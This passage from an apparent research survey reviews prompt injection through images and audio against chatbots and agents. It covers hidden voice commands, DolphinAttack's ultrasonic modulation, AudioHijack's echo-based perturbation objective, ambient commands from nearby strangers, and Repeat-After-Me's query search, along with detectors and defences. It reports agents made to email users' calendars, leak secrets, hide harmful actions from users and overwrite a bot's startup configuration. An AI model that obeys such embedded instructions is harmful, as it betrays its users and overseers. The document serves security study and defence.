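To attack commercial products, attackers have usually had to compute such changes on other models and hope that they also work on the target. In *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong et al. (2023) used this approach to make Bard describe pictures wrongly 22% of the time. It also succeeded in 45% of attempts on GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for pictures at the time, 26% on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 86% on ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu.

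These rates look much higher than the transfer rates in Zhu's test, but they measure a different kind of success. An attack on Bard succeeds if it causes a wrong description, while an injection has to produce what the attacker wants. In Zhu's test, transferred perturbations at the largest change caused a wrong answer in up to 46.2% of cases and the attacker's answer in at most 12.6%. Zhu also notes that earlier successes mostly involved pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas that test used 672 by 672.

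More recent work covers commercial models. *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection*, an entry in the company Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks, lists a preprint on attacks that need only black-box access and names GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 among the affected models. The catalogue doesn't rate the attack's severity.

### Signs in the file

Each method leaves a different trace, so a check that works for one can miss the others.

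| Hiding method | What a person might see | What would reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faint letters | A slight change of shade in a plain area | Raising the contrast, or reading the text with OCR |
| Words that appear after shrinking | Specks or odd texture | Shrinking the picture exactly as the system does |
| Optimised perturbation | Noise, or nothing | Comparing it with the original picture |

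The last check is rarely possible, because the victim usually doesn't have the original. OCR isn't reliable either. DeepKeep claims that slanting or distorting the letters was enough to get them past OCR scanners while the models could still read them.

It is mostly unknown how often people notice these traces without a special check. Zhu writes that text with a change of 8 levels is very hard to notice, and Chaikin and Sahib describe their faint text as effectively hidden from the user, but neither paper reports a test with people who didn't know what to look for. The size limit doesn't show whether people would notice the text, because it restricts how much each pixel changes but not how the changes are arranged. A shift of 8 levels is probably invisible when scattered through a dog's fur, but it may be visible when it forms a word on a plain wall. Zhu's method puts the letters in plain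 areas so that the model can read them.

Whether a user notices instructions in an image probably depends as much on whether they look at it as on how visible the text is. The instructions in Rehberger's picture and in Ghostcommit didn't need to be faint. Ghostcommit relies on nobody opening the file, so even large text would go unnoticed.

Even a user who examines an image closely may miss a hidden prompt because they are looking for something else. Clusmann and colleagues (2025) studied hidden prompts in medical images, where the person who uploads the file may be an expert at reading scans. That person is looking for disease, and could easily mistake small lettering at the edge of a scan for a label from the machine.

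Asking people whether someone has tampered with a picture prompts them to look for tampering, so it isn't a fair test of what they would notice on their own. In a test closer to ordinary use, researchers would give people a task that involves several pictures, only some of them poisoned, and see whether anyone raises a concern unprompted. They would also count how often people suspect an untouched picture, because a user who distrusts every odd shadow will catch more attacks but won't get much use out of the chatbot.

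### Signs in the reply

A user who misses the signs in the file may still notice the attack in the reply. Rehberger's prank was deliberately obvious. A description of a holiday photo that ends with a link to a login page should also make people suspicious. The slanted answers that Zhang and colleagues describe are much harder to notice because they stay on topic.

Users often don't watch an agent work, so they rely on its reply, which may leave out a harmful action. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a contest in which an attack counted only if the agent both carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. The contest covered 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, including email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude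 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These injections came from many kinds of outside data, so the rates aren't specific to images. The rates also exclude cases in which an agent took the harmful action but revealed it to the user. Still, every model failed sometimes, and an attacker who can send thousands of messages may be satisfied with a success rate of 0.5%. A normal-looking reply is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

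Users can often find better evidence outside the conversation. An email sent by the assistant may appear in the user's sent folder, and a calendar service may record which program read the calendar. DeepKeep stresses that the developer in the InkJect demonstration got no indication of the extra work, but a developer who read the code changes would have found a login system nobody had requested. Ghostcommit is harder to catch this way because the stolen passwords in the new code look like meaningless data.

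Most of these signs appear only after the harm is done, whereas a request for permission would come before it. If the Gemini CLI had asked whether to email calendar contents to an unfamiliar address, the user would have had good reason to stop, even without knowing anything about the picture. Trail of Bits tested a setup in which such requests were turned off.

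## How does the threat change with sound?

Researchers were attacking voice assistants with disguised sounds several years before chatbots could process recordings. *Cocaine Noodles*, one of the first papers on the subject, points out that the early phone assistants Siri and Google Now acted on spoken commands without distinguishing their owners' from anyone else's. An attacker therefore only had to keep the owner from recognizing the command.

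### Commands the owner can't understand

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, tried to make commands that a phone would obey but its owner wouldn't understand. A speech recogniser begins by reducing sound to a few measurements, such as which pitches are strong in each slice of about 20 milliseconds. The researchers reduced a spoken command to such measurements and turned them back into sound, which removed details that people use to follow speech but that the recogniser ignores. They didn't need to know how the recogniser worked, because they could play it different versions in advance and see which it transcribed correctly.

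The researchers tested three commands on two phones, with speakers about three metres away and some background noise. The phones recognised 85% of the normal commands and 60% of the disguised ones, but stopped recognising speech when the speakers were more than 3.5 metres away. The researchers also paid people online to transcribe the commands. Disguising "OK Google" cut the share of people who understood it from 89% to 22%, but 94% understood the disguised "call 911", compared with 87% for the normal version. The listeners could replay each clip and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a phone's owner who heard a command once would probably do worse.

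*DolphinAttack* (2017) describes commands that nobody can hear, because the attacker moves them above 20 kHz, roughly the limit of human hearing. If $s(t)$ is the spoken command and $f_c$ is an ultrasonic frequency, the attacker's speaker plays

$$u(t) = [1 + m\,s(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

This is an ultrasonic tone whose strength rises and falls with the command, and $m$ sets by how much. A perfect microphone would pass on only ultrasound, which is of no use to a speech recogniser. Real microphones distort sound slightly, so their output also includes a small multiple of

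$$u(t)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 + m\,s(t)]^2\,[1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)].$$

The cosine term has an even higher frequency, and the device filters it out. This leaves $\tfrac{1}{2} + m\,s(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 s(t)^2$, whose middle term is the spoken command. The microphone has shifted the command back into the range of speech, even though the sound in the room was inaudible.

The method worked on six assistants, including Siri and Alexa. It made an iPhone start a video call and changed the navigation in an Audi. It worked only up to about 175 cm away, according to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) also calls ultrasonic commands easy to filter out. EarArray, a detector that relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound, recognised inaudible commands with 99%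 accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

By 2018 attackers could also hide a command inside a normal recording. The Next Web (2018) reported that Carlini had used a clip of Verdi's *Requiem* to hide an instruction to open a malicious website. The clip fooled DeepSpeech, Mozilla's transcription software.

All these attackers had a simpler target than a chatbot. The recogniser turned sound into words, and the assistant matched the words to an action, such as making a call, that either ran or didn't. The owner usually wasn't asking for anything at that moment, so the attacker's command didn't have to compete with another request, and there was no later conversation for it to influence.

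### Two differences from pictures

A user who asks about a picture normally types the question, so the software can distinguish the question from the file. In a voice chat, the question and the recording can both arrive through the same microphone. Suppose someone plays a voicemail to an assistant and asks what the caller wants. If the caller says "cancel my appointment", the assistant has to report this request rather than act on it. A rule against following instructions in uploaded files is little help if the software can't tell which words came from the recording.

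A microphone also picks up sound that nobody chose to share, such as the television, an announcement in a shop or people talking at the next table. An attacker can use this for ambient delivery, in which hostile sound reaches the model through the air rather than in a file. This is still indirect prompt injection, but the user no longer passes the attack to the model. It resembles a group chat in which a stranger addresses someone else's bot and the software gives the stranger the owner's authority.

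Advice about suspicious files therefore protects people from only some audio attacks. Two studies from 2026 cover the two kinds of delivery, one in which the user gives the chatbot a poisoned recording and one in which a stranger plays sounds nearby.

### One recording for any question

In AudioHijack, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker has white-box access to the model and can alter a recording, but doesn't know what the user will type or say about it. The 2023 audio demonstrations had nearly the same threat model, but they covered only an expected question and put no limit on how much the sound could change.

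Chen and colleagues suggest several ways for a recording to reach a victim. The attacker could alter an online video or a song that people ask a chatbot about. The attacker could also join an online meeting that has an AI note-taker and send the altered sound as their own audio. An agent that collects files from messages and web pages might process a recording without the user knowing it exists. The researchers didn't test any of these routes and instead gave the files directly to the models.

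To build the recording, the attacker looks for the altered sound $\hat{x}$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M(\hat{x}, c_i),\, r\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert \hat{x} - x * h_0 \rVert_2 \;+\; \beta\,\max(\kappa - W,\ 0)$$

The first part accounts for the attacker not knowing what the user will ask. $M$ is the model, $r$ is the reply the attacker wants, and $L$ is the same kind of penalty as in the image attacks, averaged over $N$ sample instructions, $c_1$ to $c_N$, so a single recording has to work with all of them. Chen and colleagues used 100 instructions to build each recording and a different 100 to test it.

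The last part concerns attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. When an attack failed on a new instruction, the model was giving most of its attention to the user's words and little to the recording. This part adds a penalty whenever $W$, the attention on the recording, falls below a chosen level, $\kappa$. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third parts count.

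Tests on Mistral's open model Voxtral-Mini suggest that the variety of instructions matters more than the attention penalty. Recordings built with a single pair of instructions, one typed and one spoken, succeeded 18% to 65% of the time on new instructions, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings built with many instructions succeeded more than 77% of the time for every misbehaviour. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points for the single-pair recordings but only 1 to 14 for those built with many instructions.

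### Hiding the change in an echo

The middle term of the sum keeps the change hard to hear. An ordinary perturbation adds a little noise to each audio sample, which people tend to hear as an electronic hiss. AudioHijack instead changes how the recording echoes.

In a room, a listener hears each sound directly and then hears weaker copies bouncing off the walls. A program can imitate this by making each new sample a weighted sum of the current sample and earlier ones:

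$$\hat{x}(n) = \sum_{j} h(j)\,x(n-j)$$

If the original is a single click of strength 1 and the weights are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is a click followed by two fainter ones. The weights $h$ describe the room. AudioHijack starts from the measured weights of a real room, $h_0$, and adjusts them slightly for each fifth of a second of the recording. The middle part of the total penalises departures from $x * h_0$, the original recording as it would sound in that room. The added sound is made from the recording itself, so it rises and falls with the voices or music and is nearly silent when they stop.

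### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues tested whether recordings could make models misbehave in six ways: claim they couldn't hear the recording, refuse the user's request, state something false, give a phishing link, adopt a persona such as a pirate, or misuse a tool. They tested the first five on all 13 models, in 13,000 attempts with instructions that hadn't been used to build the recordings. Average success for these five ranged from 84% to 94%, as judged by three other language models. Only three of the 13 models could use tools, and the attack's average success on them ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the task. Both ends of the 79–96% range reported for the whole study therefore come from those three models.

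SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the others, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into tokens from a list of only 1,000, while two other models that use tokens have lists of more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the shorter list gives the attacker fewer possibilities to search, but they didn't test this by changing the size of the list in one model. With a short list, many slightly different sounds become the same token, so a small change to the recording may not change what the language model receives. Shortening the list for security would presumably also remove detail that the model needs to understand speech and music.

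Some models resisted in other ways. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the attacker's false claim and then corrected it. In the hardest tool test, the recording contained instructions to look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini did this 59% of the time, less often than the other two models (83% and 95%), because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

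The recordings were usually 15 seconds long, and success fell when they were much shorter. An attacker can also alter just part of a long recording. When Chen and colleagues changed 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, Gemma-3n, the smallest model, responded that it couldn't hear the audio 97% of the time. In a ten-minute clip the rate fell to 58%, but changing 30 seconds raised it to 89%. Calculating the changes took 32 to 107 minutes on two graphics cards. According to Futurism's *The Quiet Place*, Chen told *IEEE Spectrum* that building the signal takes "just half an hour", which is close to the shortest of these times.

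Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. They made the recordings using open models and then sent them to the companies' services. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent misbehaved as the attackers intended.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
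| Says it can't hear the recording | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States something false | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The first two agents are close to models whose weights anyone can download, so the attacker knew almost everything about them except how the service presents its tools to the model. The attack was noticeably weaker against Voxtral Small, which has the same kind of audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model. The researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on the open models, which also raised the success rates, though a real attacker could make the same selection.

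The study scored only text replies, even though many of these models can also reply in speech. This probably matters most for phishing, because a user can open a link in a chat window with one click but has to type in a web address that is read aloud.

### What a listener might notice

Chen and colleagues measured stealth with formulas that compare two recordings, not with a listening test. On average, the difference between the altered recordings and the reference was about 29 decibels weaker than the sound itself, or less than a seven-hundredth of its power. Altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard formula that predicts how people would rate sound quality, with a scale that ends at about 4.5. A conventional perturbation that added noise to get the same effect scored 2.23. Music hid the changes best by the decibel measure.

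These comparisons leave out the echo itself, because each altered recording was compared with a version of the original that already had a room's natural echo added. The scores therefore measure how far the attack departs from an ordinary echo, not whether people would notice that a studio recording sounds as if it had been played in a hall. Most people might notice and think nothing of it, since phone recordings often echo, but this is a guess because the study didn't include any listeners.

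Press reports were less careful. Futurism described the sound as "completely undetectable to the human ear". CyberInsider's headline, *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, suggests ultrasound, as in *DolphinAttack*, although the article describes the sound as "nearly imperceptible". Users can hear an AudioHijack recording but may not notice that someone has changed it.

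### The defences Chen and colleagues tried

Warning the model in advance, with a description of the attack and two examples in its instructions, lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request, it caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It hardly ever caught unexplained refusals or false claims that the audio was empty, because models sometimes give such replies to honest users.

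Another check hides part of the audio from the model and measures how much its predictions change. When set to miss attacks and raise false alarms at the same rate, it had an error rate of 21% to 36%. Older checks for poisoned speech, which resample or filter the recording and look for a change, did little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues think filtering doesn't remove the echo-like changes.

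The best detector was a simple classifier that used the attention inside the model, since an AudioHijack recording draws unusually strong attention away from the user's words. It caught 93% of the poisoned recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were poisoned. The 98% figure would be much lower in ordinary use, where poisoned recordings are rarer. If half the recordings in the test were poisoned, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught in a service where one recording in a thousand is poisoned.

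An attacker who knows about the detector can also lower $\kappa$ to aim for less attention. The detector then found only 69% of the attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between power and concealment, but on these numbers the attacker gives up rather little power.

### A stranger who speaks at the same time

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ambient delivery. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who wrote the 2023 definition of prompt injection.) The attacker is near someone who is talking to an agent and plays a hidden command while that person is still speaking. The timing doesn't need to be exact. The attacker has black-box access and can't see the developer's instructions or control what the user says.

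Liu and colleagues note that attacks on older assistants usually assumed a quiet room and a device nobody was using. In their scenario, the command has to compete with a louder voice and displace the request the agent is already hearing. The attacker compresses the sound so that the microphone still picks up its quiet parts, and begins the command with a phrase that makes it seem like the next step in the conversation. The most effective opening, which pretended that the user's task was finished, succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 20% for one that imitated the model's own reasoning.

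The command consists of words, so the attacker doesn't need gradients. In this respect the attack is more like faint lettering in a picture than an optimised perturbation. Liu and colleagues tried ten ways to disguise the words. The table groups these methods by what someone nearby would hear and gives the average success rate over 11 agents.

| What someone nearby would hear | Method and success rate |
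|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | Ultrasonic carrier as in *DolphinAttack* (82%), high frequency (71%) |
| Noise, or speech too distorted to follow easily | Pulse (76%), noise texture (49%), scrambled pitches (33%), inverted pitches (8%), whisper (6%) |
| Speech the user may not understand | Foreign language (72%), dialect (56%), altered speed (42%) |

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro, averaging 69.10% over the ten methods, and least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 26.95%. Flash-Lite's result doesn't necessarily mean it was more secure, because it completed only 42% of users' requests even without an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more exposed because they are better at making out hidden words. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an exception in their results. It completed the most requests without an attack (93.5%, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro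 at 93%), yet attacks on it succeeded 45% of the time, below the average for all 11 agents.

The attack often stops the agent from completing the user's own request. On average, the agents completed 76% of requests without interference and 25% under attack. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 93% to 41%. A user who asks for the air conditioning and gets no response has reason to suspect a problem, even if the sound was inaudible. But they may just repeat the request, and by then the agent may already have acted for the attacker.

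### What the tool records do and don't prove

Liu and colleagues got their main results from a simulation. They mixed the two voices digitally, gave the mixture to each agent and recorded which tools it tried to use. The tools weren't connected to real accounts or devices. The researchers caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions, and that the language model they used as a judge may have been biased.

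Both cautions matter. Some of the simulated tools, such as one that corrupts all of a user's media files, were far more dangerous than anything a phone maker is likely to offer an assistant. A real banking app would also normally ask for a password or fingerprint. But an agent that tries to call such a tool has clearly followed the wrong person's instructions, so the simulation is better evidence of whose instructions an agent follows than of how much damage would result. Elsewhere Liu and colleagues say their figures can be read as realistic lower bounds, which is hard to reconcile with their own caution.

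The ultrasonic result calls for extra caution because it depends on distortion in a physical microphone, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they reproduced that distortion in the digital mixtures. Their physical tests are more convincing on this point.

In those tests, average success from half a metre away fell from 69% when the sound came from directly in front of the device to 28% when it came from the side, at 90 degrees. Ultrasonic commands weakened noticeably with distance. Commands in a foreign language were less affected, succeeding in 10 of 12 trials with three models at two to five metres. Twelve trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an attacker doesn't always have to be within arm's reach.

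### Twenty people and a phone

Liu and colleagues then tested a commercial phone built around the Doubao assistant. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing, asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route. Each volunteer did this 30 times, ten for each of the three groups of methods. They did not know when an attack would come or what it would sound like. Some sessions took place outdoors.

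Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed them. People often noticed the noisy, distorted commands. They might hear a command in a foreign language or dialect but not understand it, and in a busy café they could dismiss it as background conversation.

In one demonstration, a hidden command made the phone text the attacker a link to the user's live location. The user had asked about the weather and a route, so a map on the screen might not have seemed strange.

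This is better evidence about listeners than Chen and colleagues offer, but it has limits that Liu and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Only 20 volunteers took part, and they came from the researchers' own laboratory. The inaudible attack used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker, which would be hard to bring into a café unnoticed. The study also asked whether people noticed anything odd about the sound, not whether they would notice the phone opening an app or sending a message.

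### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues propose a defence called CADV, which processes the sound before the agent acts on it. It first separates the microphone's input into two tracks, one for the main speaker and one for everything else. If the second track is loud enough to matter, CADV checks whether it seems to come from a different speaker, then transcribes it to see whether it contains more than laughter or a stray word. CADV blocks the input only if the second track meets all three conditions.

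CADV doesn't need a stored sample of the owner's voice. Liu and colleagues wanted it to work on shared devices, and they note that attackers can imitate a stored voice. Without a sample, CADV can detect that two people are speaking but not which of them owns the phone.

The CADV defence reduced the success rate of high-frequency commands from 71% to 2%, ultrasonic commands from 82% to 34%, and foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. On the one agent where the researchers compared defences, CADV worked better than adding warnings to the agent's instructions. They expect it to be less reliable when an attacker replays the user's own voice or makes a good copy of it.

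CADV's false alarm rate depends on the background noise. Liu and colleagues tested it on 200 harmless requests with noise from each of six locations. It wrongly blocked none of the requests at a station and at most 1.5% in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, where several people talk at once. Meetings are also where people might most want an assistant to listen to more than one voice. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious command, but admit that this would be a nuisance.

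CADV probably wouldn't stop AudioHijack, although neither team tested this. An AudioHijack recording doesn't need a second person speaking a command. The attacker's instruction first appears as words in the model's reply, so a transcript of the recording would contain nothing suspicious for CADV to detect.

It is also unclear whether an AudioHijack recording would work when played through the air. Futurism suggests that attackers could hide one in a song or film playing in the background, but Chen and colleagues sent their recordings only as files. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone would all change the sound, including the echo that the attacker had carefully adjusted. *Room for Error* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026), which simulates attacks played through the air, still describes the risks to voice-controlled systems as poorly understood.

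| Point | AudioHijack (Chen and colleagues) | *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | White-box, to the target or a closely related open model | Black-box |
| Position | Anywhere, as long as the altered recording reaches the user | Near the device, up to five metres away in the tests |
| Timing | Prepares the recording in advance, without knowing when or how the user will ask about it | Plays the command while the user is speaking |
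| What the user hears | The expected recording with a slight echo, which nobody tested on listeners | Nothing, noise or unfamiliar speech, tested on 20 volunteers |

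## What must the attacker know about the model and the user's question?

Someone who poisons a file in advance may not know which model will process it or what the user will ask about it. An attacker can also know one without the other. A person who has downloaded a chatbot's weights may have no idea what the victim will type, while a job applicant can guess that a recruiter will ask whether the applicant is suitable without knowing which chatbot the recruiter uses. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker knew about the model and the question.

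### A grid of what attackers know

The most an attacker can know about a model is its weights, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed in 2023. Some attackers have a close relative of the target instead, like the open models that let AudioHijack reach commercial voice agents, or one part of it, like the vision encoder in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. Others have only surrogates. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used eight open encoders to compute altered pictures for commercial models, an attack they call VISTA. An attacker may also have nothing except the ability to send files to the target and read its replies. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, built an attack from such queries. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who made AudioHijack.)

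Querying the target gives the attacker replies from the model under attack, which a surrogate can't provide. Those replies don't show which pixels to change. The attacker can get gradients from a surrogate, but they are computed for a different model.

The attacker's knowledge of the question also varies. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* presents CrossMPI, an attack in which the attacker knows both the user's exact words and the original picture. More often, the attacker prepares for a plausible set of questions. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey and colleagues trained each picture over many user prompts, and the attacks by Zhang and colleagues and AudioHijack later used much the same approach. The attack is hardest when the picture has to work with a question the attacker made no attempt to predict.

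Attackers can also know the question but have to guess the picture. In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider a user who copies a ready-made prompt from a sharing site and adds a picture, unaware that an attacker wrote the prompt and ended it with an attack string.

| What the attacker has | Question known | One of a plausible set | Question unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | Bagdasaryan and colleagues' demonstrations | *Image Hijacks*; Zhang and colleagues; AudioHijack | |
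| A close relative of the target, or part of it | Zhu's transferred perturbations | AudioHijack against commercial agents | *Jailbreak in Pieces* |
| Only other models | CrossMPI; Repeat-After-Me, built on one commercial model and sent to another | VISTA without queries | |
| Queries to the target | Repeat-After-Me, main test; Zhu's faint words | VISTA with queries | Repeat-After-Me, moved to another question |

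The empty cell in the third row is the case where a stranger posts a picture online for anyone to give to any chatbot, with any question. None of these studies tests this case, though it is close to how most people would imagine the threat. The empty cell in the first row matters less, because AudioHijack tested its recordings only with instructions it had not used to build them.

### Perturbations that don't carry over

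Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks built using open models mostly failed on other models. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and types the question, so wrongly guessing the question can't explain the failures.

Zhu found much the same in 2025, even when the large target model used the same vision encoder as the smaller model on which Zhu computed the attack. Few attackers of closed models have that advantage. One of these transfer attacks altered a photo of a dog or cat until the encoder's output resembled the average output for another breed, but the target seldom gave the attacker's answer. Sharing an encoder had worked much better in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, but on older models.

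### Four requirements for a practical attack

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier studies made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. They set four requirements:

- The user asks a specific, realistic question about the picture, so the injected task has to compete with a genuine one.
- The attacker changes only the picture, and can't touch the user's words, the developer's instructions or the earlier conversation.
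- The attacker gets a particular harmful result, such as a tool call with chosen details. A worse answer or a different tone doesn't count.
- The attack works on leading commercial models through their public interfaces, without weights or gradients.

In their assessment, *Image Hijacks* and the 2023 image attacks by Carlini and colleagues meet every requirement except the last. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which slants the model's answers, meets only the requirements about the user's question and the picture. Visual jailbreaks do not meet the requirement about the user's question because the user already wants the harmful result.

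The list is demanding, but it allows the attacker to know the question and the victim to notice the attack. Chen and colleagues say only that the picture would ideally look plausible in its setting.

The main test used 100 document images, each with a question about its contents. The model also had a tool that it was supposed to call only if the user's request explicitly required it. An attack succeeded if the model called the tool the attacker had chosen, with exactly the right details and in the format that triggers a real action. Merely describing the call or writing code for it counted as a failure.

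Repeat-After-Me writes the start of the attacker's preferred reply on the picture. A second language model rewords this text in response to the target model's answers. The table compares the attack's results, in percent, with those of other attacks on three commercial models.

| Attack on tool calls | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE: perturbation computed on four CLIP encoders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
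| TransferEns: perturbation computed on three small open models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoTTA: perturbation that imitates a picture of the instruction | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| An ordinary written instruction | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Repeat-After-Me, first attempt | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Repeat-After-Me, full search | 47 | 47 | 85 |

The zero for TransferEns is the most informative of these zeros because Chen and colleagues built it to make transfer as likely as possible, with modern surrogates, high-resolution pictures and no limit on how much the pixels could change. It also failed on larger open models from the same families as its surrogates, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The researchers conclude that the problem is transfer itself, not low resolution. However, their main results don't include how often the pictures worked on the surrogates, and a failure to transfer is most informative when the original attack was strong.

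The comparison also favours Repeat-After-Me, because its full search could make up to 1,600 attempts per case, while the perturbations were made on surrogate models without feedback from the target. The first-attempt row is a fairer match. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the first-attempt success rates of 4% and 6% over 100 cases aren't clearly better than zero. Written words succeeded without any search in about a third of cases on Gemini, but on the other two models nearly all the gain came from querying the target.

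### What the queries buy

The search runs for up to 50 rounds and tries 32 versions of the text in each. Successful searches took a median of 17 rounds for Claude Opus 4.7, 12 for GPT-5.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or roughly 540, 380 and 32 queries. An attacker could send these from their own account, though Chen and colleagues say the cost of the models is substantial.

The 47% figure is the share of cases in which the search found a working picture after testing with the user's question. It isn't the chance that a picture prepared for one conversation will work in another user's. To estimate that, the researchers moved successful wording to another random document with a different question, and separately sent pictures built against Claude Opus 4.7 to the other two models.

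| Target | Rehearsed on the target with the user's question | Different question and picture | Built against Claude Opus 4.7 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 56% | 39% |

On these figures, changing the model lowers the attacker's success rate more than changing the question does. Chen and colleagues didn't test both changes at once, so the rate for an attacker who knows neither the model nor the question could be lower than any of these.

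The attacker doesn't use the developer's instructions when writing the text. But the search sends its queries to an agent that has those instructions, so a real attacker would need access to the same product or a good imitation of it. Access is easy to get if the chatbot is public, though the attacker still can't test the text with the victim's own conversation or saved memories.

This is a particular problem for the study's test of stealing private information. The researchers put details about fictional people in the developer's instructions, along with an order not to reveal them. Repeat-After-Me extracted the chosen detail from Claude Opus 4.7 in 90% of cases and from each of the other two commercial models in 99%. In this test, too, the search queried a model that already had the details. A real attacker with that access would learn the secret as soon as one query succeeded, and wouldn't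 need a victim to upload anything. To steal someone else's details, they would have to build the image using a stand-in profile and hope that it worked on the real one. The researchers measured this kind of transfer only for tool calls.

The text also has to be fairly visible to work on two of the models. When the researchers made the line nearly the same shade as the page, success on tool calls dropped from 47% to 0% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who glances at the picture could notice text visible enough to work on Claude or GPT, though nobody has tested whether people would.

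In all these tests the picture was part of the user's message, as it is when someone uploads a file. The researchers expect the attack to be weaker when a tool fetches the picture, because developers train models to give tool results less weight than the user's words, but they didn't test this. If they are right, models give an uploaded picture some of the extra weight they give the user's words.

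### A picture posted to someone else's bot

OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own devices and connect to their chats. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw bot on Discord, a group messaging service, in a channel where an untrusted member sends it messages. The attacker wants the bot to overwrite a configuration file that it loads every time it starts. The new file would contain a sentence permitting something the owner hasn't authorised, such as running commands from an outside website. An attempt succeeded only if the bot made exactly the right call and posted nothing else that might alert anyone.

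| Target | Message only | Message and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The researchers spent up to 1,600 steps improving the text-only attack, while the combined attack used a basic message and improved only the picture. The picture clearly adds a great deal, perhaps because OpenClaw surrounds strangers' messages with warnings that may not cover words inside a picture. But the researchers give no rate for the picture alone, so the 90% applies only to the message and picture together.

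This is the group-chat case, in which a stranger addresses someone else's bot, rather than user-carried injection. The attacker writes the accompanying message, so the picture doesn't compete with an honest question, which may be why the rate is so much higher than the 47% in the main test. The harm can outlast the conversation, because the altered file becomes part of the bot's trusted instructions the next time it starts, and the attacker can delete the original messages.

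The researchers also sent one picture and one message to a real OpenClaw agent, which then downloaded and ran a harmful script. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the easier of the two models to attack in the simulation. The researchers don't report testing a real agent that ran on GPT-5.5.

### Higher rates without access to the target

Two other studies report much more success with perturbations on models the attacker couldn't inspect.

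CrossMPI alters a picture to make a model answer a different question from the one the user typed. In one test, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the altered picture should make the model name a sheep, as if the question were about an animal. The attacker computes the alteration on an open model, trying both to make the wanted answer more likely and to imitate the activations that the attacker's own question and picture would produce in the model's middle layers, where the picture and the typed words combine.

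The choice of layers made little difference. On one version of MiniGPT-4, pictures built using the middle layers succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 89% for early layers and 87% for final ones.

The average success rate was 66.36% over three sets of pictures and six open models, none of them commercial. This average uses the source model that worked best for each target, which a real attacker might not know. Success also varied widely by target, from 81% to 96% on BLIP-2, an older open model, to only 13% to 29% on the more recent Qwen2.5-VL, even though the attacker used that model's immediate predecessor as the source. The researchers found that pictures carried over better between models with similar designs, and they list the attack's dependence on particular questions as a limitation.

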